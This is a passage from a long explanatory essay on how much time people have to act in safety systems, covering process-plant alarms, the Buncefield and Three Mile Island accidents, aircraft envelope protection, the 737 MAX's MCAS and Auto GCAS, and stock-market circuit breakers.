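| Time to diagnose | Chance of failure, Swain's standard curve | Chance of failure, fitted to the cited figures |
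|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 10% | 10% |
| 20 min | 1% | 3.6% |
| 30 min | 0.1% | 1.7% |

On either curve, an operator with ten minutes to diagnose the problem fails one time in ten, which is the limit for a tenfold credit. Ordinary alarm hardware fails in 4.5 percent of cases, which raises the total failure rate to 14 percent. With 20 minutes for diagnosis, the total is 8 percent on the fitted curve, so the 20-minute rule fits a tenfold credit much better. These figures don't include the time the operator needs to walk to a valve.

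The operator in the example only narrowly qualifies as a safeguard. Noticing and acting take five of the 20 minutes available, which leaves 15 for diagnosis. On the fitted curve, the operator and the hardware together then fail in just under 10 percent of cases. If the vessel heats twice as fast, only five minutes remain for diagnosis, and they fail in about 26 percent. Layer of protection analysis then gives the operator no credit, even though the operator would still save the vessel about three times in four. This is a sensible simplification, because estimates of the heating rate are rarely good enough to justify finer distinctions.

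Simulator results suggest that the difficulty of the diagnosis matters at least as much as the time available. EPRI timed control-room crews in the 1980s and found that a lognormal curve fitted their response times reasonably well. But it also developed a separate method for misdiagnosis, because a curve based only on time predicts almost no failures when the window is long. In a later international study at the Halden simulator in Norway, 14 crews had to identify and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. One crew missed the 20-minute limit when the symptoms were clear, and seven missed a 25-minute limit when another fault hid the usual signs of radiation.

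### Buncefield, 2005

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. At about 3 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck. The screen showed a constant level while petrol kept flowing in, and the high-level alarms did not sound because they used the same gauge.

A separate switch near the top of the tank should have sounded an alarm and stopped the flow, but it did neither. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the people who installed and maintained it had not understood this. The tank overflowed at about 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded at 6:01. The explosion and fire injured 43 people and cost about £1 billion.

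The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, five times what the strictest minimum-time rule requires. The tank was receiving petrol, so a constant reading was a sign of trouble, but only to someone who compared the reading with the flow. The supervisors relied on the alarms to know when to act, and they had worked long hours of overtime.

In terms of the earlier example, a stuck gauge is the initial fault. It also silences the alarm, so the operator's failure probability is 1 instead of 0.1. The disabled switch also has a failure probability of 1, so the expected accident rate equals the rate at which the gauge sticks. The example's figure for that rate is once in ten years, but the real gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months.

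Industry and regulators responded by relying less on people. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) called for overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge and preferably automatic. The group thought an operator was unlikely to be able to form part of a system above integrity level 1. It also wanted the receiving site to have ultimate control over filling through its own valves, and each tank to have enough empty space at the top for the response to take effect.

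That space depends on the flow rate. In a tank 25 metres across, about the size of the one at Buncefield, the level rises 28 centimetres in 15 minutes at 550 cubic metres an hour. At 890 cubic metres an hour, the rate the pipeline reached shortly before the explosion, it rises 45 centimetres. An operator who isn't told about the higher flow has more than a third less time than planned.

Independence remained the hardest condition to assess correctly. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven analyses that fuel sites had submitted to HSE. Some handled dependence between the initial fault and the safeguards inconsistently, and most used some data that were unsuitable or very uncertain. One site had operators watching the tank gauges, with a separate high-level alarm as backup. The alarm had its own wiring, but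 both safeguards relied on staff contacting a ship to ask it to stop pumping.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned off most of the automatic protection even though it was working, unlike at Buncefield, where it was out of service.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Within about eight seconds, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down. The valve should have closed a few seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. After two minutes, the falling pressure started the emergency pumps, which forced water into the reactor. Less than three minutes later, operators shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction of its capacity.

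They did this because their instruments showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. Their training had taught them never to let this tank fill completely, because the system would then lose the steam cushion that controls its pressure. But the water in the reactor system was starting to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser while the system as a whole was losing water. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

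The leak continued until a supervisor arriving for the next shift closed a backup valve, two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began. By then severe damage to the core had begun, and about half of the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

A minimum-time rule would not have caught this problem. The core stayed under water for more than an hour and a half, so an analyst checking whether the crew had time to close the backup valve would have found several times the 30 minutes that the strictest rules require. The event failed the conditions that call for a clear indication and a written response. The stuck valve with its misleading light was also close to the unfamiliar kind of fault for which Bridges and colleagues refuse to credit an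 operator's response.

Rules that give operators no credit for the first 10 or 30 minutes protect against a crew that does too little in that time, but they do not stop the crew from acting. At Three Mile Island, the crew took a harmful action in the fifth minute. Layer of protection analysis has no entry for a person who disables another layer.

IEC 61511 makes protection easier to start than to cancel. A plant normally needs a manual way to trigger the safety instrumented system, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the system's logic. Once the system has brought the process to a safe state, the process normally has to stay there until someone resets the system.

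Pumping in emergency cooling water indefinitely can create its own dangers, so someone has to decide when to stop. In April 1979 the NRC therefore told the owners of similar reactors to keep the emergency pumps running after an automatic start until either the pumps had run for at least 20 minutes and the reactor water was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point, or the low-pressure pumps had taken over and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes.

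## Who should have the last word when a pilot and the automation disagree within seconds?

After Three Mile Island, the NRC restricted when operators could switch off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Pilots can face a similar conflict with automation, but they may have only seconds to resolve it. An airliner can stall or dive before its crew works out whether the pilot or the computer is mistaken.

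### What the computers limit

A wing meets the oncoming air at an angle called the angle of attack. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical angle. Beyond that, air no longer flows smoothly over the wing, lift falls and the aircraft stalls. Pilots can also endanger an aircraft by flying too fast, banking too steeply or pulling up so hard that they overload the wings. Engineers express that load in g, where 1 g is the load in level flight.

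Flight envelope protection keeps an aircraft within limits on quantities such as load factor and angle of attack, whatever the pilot commands. It relies on fly-by-wire control, in which computers read the pilot's stick and send electrical commands to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The computers can therefore reduce a command that would exceed a limit. If a pilot pulls the stick fully back on an Airbus A330 in cruise, they hold the aircraft to at most 2.5 g and a safe angle of attack.

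Protection needs reliable measurements, so the computers give up some of it when sensors fail. Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB, describe three sets of rules on the A330, known as control laws:

| Control law | When it applies | What the computers limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Systems are working | Angle of attack, load, pitch (nose up or down), roll and high speed |
| Alternate | Certain failures or combinations of failures | No high angle-of-attack protection; some other limits work differently |
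| Direct | Further failures | Nothing; the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick |

The change of law can come when pilots most need help. In June 2009, an Air France A330 over the Atlantic switched to alternate law after ice blocked its speed sensors. The pilots held the nose too high, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. In normal law, the computers would have prevented the stall. French investigators found that the fault messages had not helped the crew diagnose the blocked sensors quickly, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

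### Should a pilot be able to push through a limit?

Airbus uses hard limits, which a pilot in normal law cannot exceed however much force they apply to the stick. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have soft limits. The control column gets heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall or excessive speed, and the wheel pushes back when the bank exceeds about 35 degrees, but a pilot who uses enough force can go further.

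The main argument for hard limits is that they save time. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get close to the best climb the aircraft can safely make. Without a hard limit, the pilot has to pull hard while feeling for the edge of a stall.

Supporters of soft limits reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that the computer may be acting on false data. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost thrust in one engine in February 1985, rolled over and fell from 41,000 to about 9,500 feet. The load reached about 5 g, twice the design limit, and damaged the tail, but the aircraft landed safely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gentler recovery might also have worked in the remaining altitude, and envelope protection might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

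The best-known case in favour of protection is the landing on the Hudson River in January 2009, after geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320. The captain started a small auxiliary generator early, which kept the aircraft in normal law, the control mode that includes stall protection. He could fly slowly and hold the stick back without risking a stall, and all 155 people on board survived. US investigators credited the generator and the stall protection with improving the outcome. They also found that the software had weakened the aircraft's response to the captain's nose-up commands just before the aircraft hit the water.

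Nobody can count the accidents envelope protection has prevented, because a pilot who pulls too hard and doesn't stall continues the flight. Accidents that protection causes lead to detailed investigations, so the published record makes it look worse than it is.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units started sending brief false readings. Each unit supplies measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack to the flight control computers. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew received a stream of false stall and overspeed warnings. No message indicated a problem with the flight controls.

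Two minutes after the first spike, the computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back on his stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it fell 150 feet. It then responded, and lost 690 feet in all before climbing back. The drop threw unbelted people against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and again the aircraft did not respond to the captain's stick for at least two seconds.

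To guard against false readings, the computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that this method failed if two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, because the second arrived just as the computers stopped using the last good value, so they accepted it as real.

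The captain could not have prevented the first dive. He had two minutes of warnings, but none indicated that the aircraft was about to dive, and once it did he had no control for two seconds. The false command ended on its own in less than two seconds, before he could have diagnosed anything. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the software flaw could have caused anything worse. This was the only such upset in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and Airbus changed the software.

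Comparing sensors doesn't help when most of them are wrong in the same way. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar values, and the computers used their readings and rejected the third sensor's. Protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew regained normal handling by switching off part of the air data system to put the aircraft into alternate law. They could do this because they had several minutes and plenty of height.

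### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has mechanical links between the pilots' controls and the tail, and no flight envelope protection of the Airbus kind. But its larger engines made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would not need simulator training.

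MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a false high reading could activate it in normal flight if the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. It then moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing's early design limited the movement to 0.6 degrees, which took about two seconds. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds.

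Pilots could respond in three ways. They could pull back on the control column, which raises the nose with the elevators, the smaller surfaces behind the stabiliser. They could trim, using switches on the column to drive the stabiliser back with its electric motor. Or they could cut off power to the motor and turn the stabiliser by hand. If they trimmed, MCAS waited five seconds and started again. A crew that removed only 2 degrees of every 2.5 would be 2 degrees out of trim after four rounds, and pulling on the column would become steadily harder.

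On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic trim system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain countered it each time while he was flying, but after he handed over control, the first officer did not trim enough. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that the rules allow for short periods. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

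On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right. Soon after the second MCAS activation, the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had expected crews to do. But they had not first returned the stabiliser to its proper position, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, they apparently restored power and trimmed briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

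### Where the three seconds came from

Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which allowed about one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react. KNKT quotes the guidance on autopilot failures, under which test pilots should wait "at least 3 seconds" after recognising a failure before they start to recover. The three-second delay was therefore originally a minimum for tests, but Boeing used it to predict how quickly airline crews would act. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification found no studies supporting the FAA's times, according to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

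Here is how the assumption compares with what pilots did:

| Case | Response |
|---|---|
| FAA guidance | Starts to recover about 4 seconds after the failure |
| Boeing simulator, 2012, first pilot | About 4 seconds, with help from the other pilot |
| Boeing simulator, 2012, second pilot | More than 10 seconds to cut off the stabiliser motor |
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Pulled the column in 2–3 seconds; took 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem |
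| Lion Air 610 | Pulled the column in under 2 seconds; trimmed after about 10; never identified the problem |
| Ethiopian 302 | First trimmed about 12 seconds after MCAS started |

The Lion Air pilots met the three-second assumption for the first step, pulling back almost as soon as they felt the nose drop. Pulling back on the column had stopped the stabiliser motor on earlier 737s, but on this aircraft it did not stop the motor or MCAS. To stop MCAS for good, a crew had to recognise the fault and choose the right procedure, which took far longer. Boeing had assumed that pilots would also trim promptly and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves by itself without stopping. But MCAS did stop, including whenever the pilots trimmed, so it did not look like a runaway.

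False data from the same sensor also caused other alarms. The captain's column shook to warn of a stall, and messages reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without these alarms, so the tests could not show how long a crew would take to find the cause among them. On the earlier Lion Air flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew by pointing out that the aircraft was diving.

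Raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees also made a slow response more dangerous. At 0.27 degrees per second, a pilot who trims after four seconds has about 1.1 degrees to undo, and one who waits ten seconds has the full 2.5. Under the early design, both would have had 0.6 degrees to undo. KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted activation had covered the smaller movement but not the 2.5 degrees.

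### How an assumed reaction led to a single sensor

Boeing's safety calculation depended on the pilots' response, much as a process plant's can depend on an operator's response to an alarm. If pilots responded promptly, an unwanted activation counted as a "major" failure, which adds work but doesn't normally endanger the aircraft. The rules allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

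Boeing had recorded 25 false stall warnings on its 737s in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is about one in 10 million hours, which is rare enough if the failure is classed as major, borderline if it is hazardous, and about 100 times too frequent if it is catastrophic. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond too slowly, it could not have justified relying on a single sensor.

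Some Boeing engineers had asked the right questions. After the 2012 simulator test, one asked whether the company should treat the failure as catastrophic, because some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. In December 2015 another asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot struggled with repeated activations, participants in a review meeting decided that no redesign for sensor failures was needed. Boeing told the House committee that its experts had expected crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques. That was reasonable for pilots who knew what was happening, but Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

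The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, as Shepardson (2019) reported from FAA testimony to Congress. The sensors in the two crashes differed by about 21 and 59 degrees, so this rule would have kept MCAS off in both. After MCAS has acted once, it can act again only if the original problem has fully gone away. Before the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, it required that pilots always be able to overcome MCAS with the column alone, so the crew can now keep control while it works out what is wrong.

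### A system that waits for the pilot

The US Air Force took a different approach to a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Crashes in which a working aircraft flies into terrain account for 26 percent of the service's aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Older systems only warned the pilot, which does not help one who has fainted from a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that further large reductions in crashes would require a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

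The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system levels the wings and pulls up at about 5 g. This resembles runtime assurance, in which a simple verified monitor takes over from a complex controller, except that Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot.

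The main design decision for Auto GCAS was how long it should wait before acting. If it acts early, it will interrupt pilots who are deliberately flying low and in control. Fighter pilots normally stay at least about 1.5 seconds from the point of impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Auto GCAS acts when a pilot has between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left to react. Deliberate low flying will therefore almost never trigger it, and a pilot who does trigger it probably no longer has time to recover unaided.

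The designers of the ground collision avoidance system ranked avoiding unnecessary interventions above saving the aircraft, because pilots who stopped trusting the system could switch it off and lose its protection. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that a gentle pull-up can also annoy pilots, who know they could have waited longer and pulled harder.

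One rescue shows how little time there can be to intervene. A student pilot fainted in a hard turn during mock combat, and 22 seconds later his F-16 was nearly 50 degrees nose-down and going supersonic. Fighter Sweep reports that his instructor, flying another aircraft, told him three times in about four seconds to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up from 8,760 feet at 652 knots.

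At that speed and an angle of 55 degrees, the aircraft was descending about 900 feet per second. A 5 g pull-up from such a dive takes roughly 3,800 feet if the speed stays constant, so it must start several seconds before impact. The instructor saw the danger in time but could only use the radio. An airliner limited to 2.5 g would need about 9,400 feet to recover, so a similar system would have to act much earlier and would interrupt crews more often when nothing was wrong.

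Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Before the Air Force installed it, officials projected that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16, according to DefenceTalk. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and has an interest in a high count, but Auto GCAS acts so late that most of these aircraft would probably have crashed without it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. The F-35 has carried it since 2019.

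The computer can have the last word in Auto GCAS because its interventions are brief, seldom wrong and easy for the pilot to understand. MCAS, acting on false data, repeated its command for minutes without explanation when nothing was wrong. The Qantas computers' interventions were also wrong and hard to understand, but they were brief, which may be why everyone on that flight survived.

### Certification since 2020

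In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. It wanted the FAA to then rewrite its guidance to require those methods, and to re-examine the reaction times it already accepts. The NTSB also asked for cockpit systems that tell pilots which of several alarms to deal with first, partly to reduce the time crews need to respond.

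In December 2020, the US Congress passed a certification reform law that, among other things, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. An FAA rule on system safety assessments, published in August 2024, tightened the treatment of hidden failures that leave an aircraft one fault away from disaster. Such failures are a separate problem from unrealistic assumptions about how quickly pilots react.

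A working group at the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the recommendations made after the MAX crashes, and its report (GAMA, 2023) includes pilot response time among its twelve topics. In December 2024 the group published a method for predicting crew errors, which covers how to identify them, rate their severity and check the predictions.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) covers how to choose test pilots who represent the people who will fly the aircraft. The choice matters because a manufacturer's own test pilots are likely to know the system and expect a failure. GAMA submitted the report to the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators, and the report's recommendations are binding only if regulators adopt them. GAMA's members build aircraft and have an interest in keeping tests affordable.

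The FAA proposed a broader update of its rules for transport aircraft on 26 June 2026. The US Department of Transportation (2026) called it "both deregulatory and relieving" when it extended the comment period, which ends on 24 September according to the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*. The main changes listed in AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* concern cabin interiors and propulsion controls, and none concerns how long a pilot takes to respond to a failure.

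## Do trading halts give people time to act?

An exchange can stop trading while people work out what is happening, but a pilot can't pause an aircraft in flight and operators can't pause a grid. A trading halt is an automatic pause triggered by a price move. If nobody trades a share for 15 minutes, its last price stands and no equipment overheats. A halt therefore gives people more time, whereas a relay has to act within the time available. The halt interrupts the fall without correcting the price, and leaves people to decide what the shares are worth before trading resumes.

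Halts also have drawbacks. Someone who needs cash that afternoon can't sell, and a firm that has just bought shares can't limit its risk by selling something similar. News keeps arriving during the halt, so prices may be much lower when trading resumes.

### How the American halts work

Trading halts are also called circuit breakers, and the broadest one depends on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies that a computer recalculates every second. If the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., all trading in US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the day. These rules date from 2012, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

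Trading in an individual stock is limited to a price band. In 2015, a large company's band extended 5 percent above and below the average price of the previous five minutes, or 10 percent near the start and end of the day (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). With a 5 percent band and an average of $100, nobody could trade below $95. If the lowest price any seller would accept stayed at $95 for more than 15 seconds, trading paused for at least five minutes.

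The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) has a much shorter pause for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The pause guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a given level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

| Halt | Trigger | Length | What people can do meanwhile |
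|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide | S&P 500 down 7 or 13 percent on the day | 15 minutes | Enter or cancel orders for the reopening auction |
| Market-wide, final level | S&P 500 down 20 percent | Rest of the day | Wait until the next day |
| Single share | Best price stuck at a band for 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes | Enter or cancel orders for the reopening auction |
| S&P 500 futures (2010 settings) | Stop orders that would move the price more than 6 index points | 5 seconds | Add, change or cancel orders with a stated price |

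In a market-wide halt, computers detect the fall in prices and signal the exchanges to stop trading. New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) staff open a conference call with other exchanges and regulators when a halt looks likely. CME staff listen to the call and halt trading in the related futures by hand, which took them about a minute in March 2020. After the 15-minute halt, each exchange holds an auction in the shares it lists to find a price that matches buyers with sellers.

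### From 1987 to the first halt

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. Trading broke down in places, even though no rule required a halt. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

The first rules, approved in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of 12 and 19 percent. As the Dow rose, the same point drops became smaller percentages. In 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, which was not enough to make up for the rise.

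On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the first trigger for a trading halt at 2:36 p.m., when it was down only 4.54 percent. Trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little evidence of a shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The following April, the exchanges replaced the point triggers with declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

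### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The new triggers were too wide to halt trading in the next crisis. On 6 May 2010 the US market fell more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC. At its lowest, the Dow was about 9 percent below the previous day's close, short of the 10 percent trigger, which in any case no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

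The only exchange-wide pause that mattered was CME's. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, gave Congress the details in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. Just before 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the main S&P 500 futures contract was trading a little under 1,070. Selling by several firms took it to 1,062. A stop order for 150 contracts then took it to 1,058.25, triggering another of the same size that took it to 1,056. In half a second, the price had fallen 12.75 points, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer had widened from 0.25 points to 6.5.

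The exchange's computer stopped matching orders for five seconds. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the contract was back at 1,097. Duffy credited the pause with stabilising the market. He was defending his own exchange, and he also mentioned several firms buying at the low, so the recovery may have been about to start anyway. Still, the pause came while automatic sales were triggering one another, and five seconds was enough to interrupt that process.

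Five seconds is too short for most people to find out why a price has collapsed and decide what to do about it. The pause mainly helped trading programs and traders who were already watching. The fund manager whose large automated sale contributed to the crash didn't stop the sale during the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the regulators' final report, reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 and continued until 2:51.

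Many trading firms also had their own pauses. Their programs shut down when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. This protected each firm but removed buyers from the market. While the futures recovered, some individual shares kept falling for minutes, and a few traded at one cent.

Duffy also blamed an NYSE rule that slowed trading in falling shares on that exchange alone. Orders moved to other venues with fewer buyers, and prices there fell further, much as a tripped power line overloads neighbouring lines.

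In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule for all exchanges that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved the price bands that later replaced this rule, along with the present market-wide triggers, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*.

### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

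The price bands had their first severe test on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, after stock markets fell steeply in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) counts 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products were funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that trading in one fund paused 11 times.

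Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that about 60 percent of the halts came while prices were rising back from their lows. The bands limit rises as well as falls, and they follow recent prices even when those prices are absurd. Suppose that panic selling takes a fund worth $100 down to $70, and that each pause lets it rise by only one band. With 5 percent bands, it would need seven pauses, or more than 35 minutes, to get back to about $100, and with 10 percent bands it would need three. Reopening auctions could sometimes move the price further, but some had limits of their own.

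A five-minute halt gave buyers time to enter an order, but many of the prices they needed to value a fund were missing. NYSE relied partly on human traders to open shares on volatile days. At 9:35, five minutes after the start of trading, it had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. In a NYSE study, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) concluded that so many rapid halts hid information and slowed the recovery. A halt in one fund also stopped firms from using it to offset the risk of buying another.

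NYSE had a reason to play down its own slow opening. But a large fund that held only Nasdaq shares, all of which opened on time, also traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, which supports NYSE's account.

Investors had very different amounts of time to act. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that his clients had lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening, because stop orders meant to limit losses to 15 percent sold at losses of 30 percent. Another tried to buy funds that he thought had fallen too far, but prices recovered before he could finish typing his orders.

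The slow opening also kept the market-wide halt from triggering. The S&P 500 index used only prices from the exchange that listed each company, so a NYSE share that hadn't opened still counted at Friday's closing price. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints part of an SEC staff note, reports that the published index fell only 5.2 percent. The largest fund tracking it fell 7.8 percent, and the fund's holdings, valued at the latest trades on all exchanges, fell 8 percent. An index based on those trades would have crossed the 7 percent threshold for a halt.

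Exchanges also reopened shares in different ways, and ICI, the US fund industry's association, thought this might have added to the volatility. NYSE's exchange for funds had introduced automatic extensions, which made a halt last longer if buy and sell orders were still far out of balance, but Nasdaq had not yet done so in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without this feature were more likely to pause again within 30 minutes of reopening. The exchanges list different funds, so this doesn't prove that the extensions made the difference, but it supports basing the length of a halt on the balance of orders as well as on time.

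### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide halt finally operated under the 2012 rules when the COVID-19 pandemic reached Europe and the United States.

| Date | S&P 500 reached −7 percent at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

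The halt mechanism worked well. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options series. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the minute or so before CME staff stopped futures trading, and options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. Every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Reopening was fastest on 18 March, partly because firms had already been through three halts in nine days.

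Most of the people who used the time were professionals. The five firms that were most active in January's opening auctions had an even larger share of most of the reopening auctions. They also had far more than 15 minutes' warning before the first three halts, because S&P 500 futures had already fallen overnight to CME's 5 percent limit, below which nobody could trade them. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, so in effect it delayed the start of trading to 9:45.

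The MWCB Working Group thought the halts calmed the market, because second-to-second price movements settled after each reopening. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's global body, also judged the halts effective. Exchanges run the halts and employ many of the people who reviewed them. Neither finding shows what would have happened without a halt, and prices usually settle as a trading day goes on.

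*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in share trading around halts with changes in a control group. Prices moved more just after reopening, and the gap between bids and offers widened, which made trading more expensive. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. These results fit the idea that halts bring in buyers who need time to find bargains, but not the simpler claim that halts calm the next few minutes of trading.

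The index fell further after all four halts. That alone doesn't mean the halts failed, because the news was bad and a halt isn't meant to hold prices up.

### Does an approaching halt speed up the fall?

Investors know where the triggers for a trading halt are, and some may sell early to avoid being trapped, which could make prices fall faster. Economists call this the magnet effect. A power grid's frequency, by contrast, doesn't fall faster because load shedding is about to start.

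In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model a market in which every investor acts rationally and trading halts if prices fall far enough. In the model, an investor who has borrowed to buy shares can normally sell some as the price falls, but can't do so during a halt and might end up owing more than the shares are worth. Such investors therefore sell shares to reduce their borrowing before a halt, and the buyers are more pessimistic and pay less. As the trigger gets closer, trading increases and prices swing more widely, which makes a halt more likely.

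A standard formula shows how strong this could be. If prices move randomly, with no tendency up or down, the chance of falling a further distance d before the close is roughly

P = 2 · [1 − Φ(d / σ)]

where σ is the typical size of the price change over the rest of the day and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that the index is down 5 percent, so d is about 2 points. If σ is 1.5 points, the chance of a halt is about 18 percent. If fear of the halt doubles σ to 3 points, the chance rises to about 50 percent.

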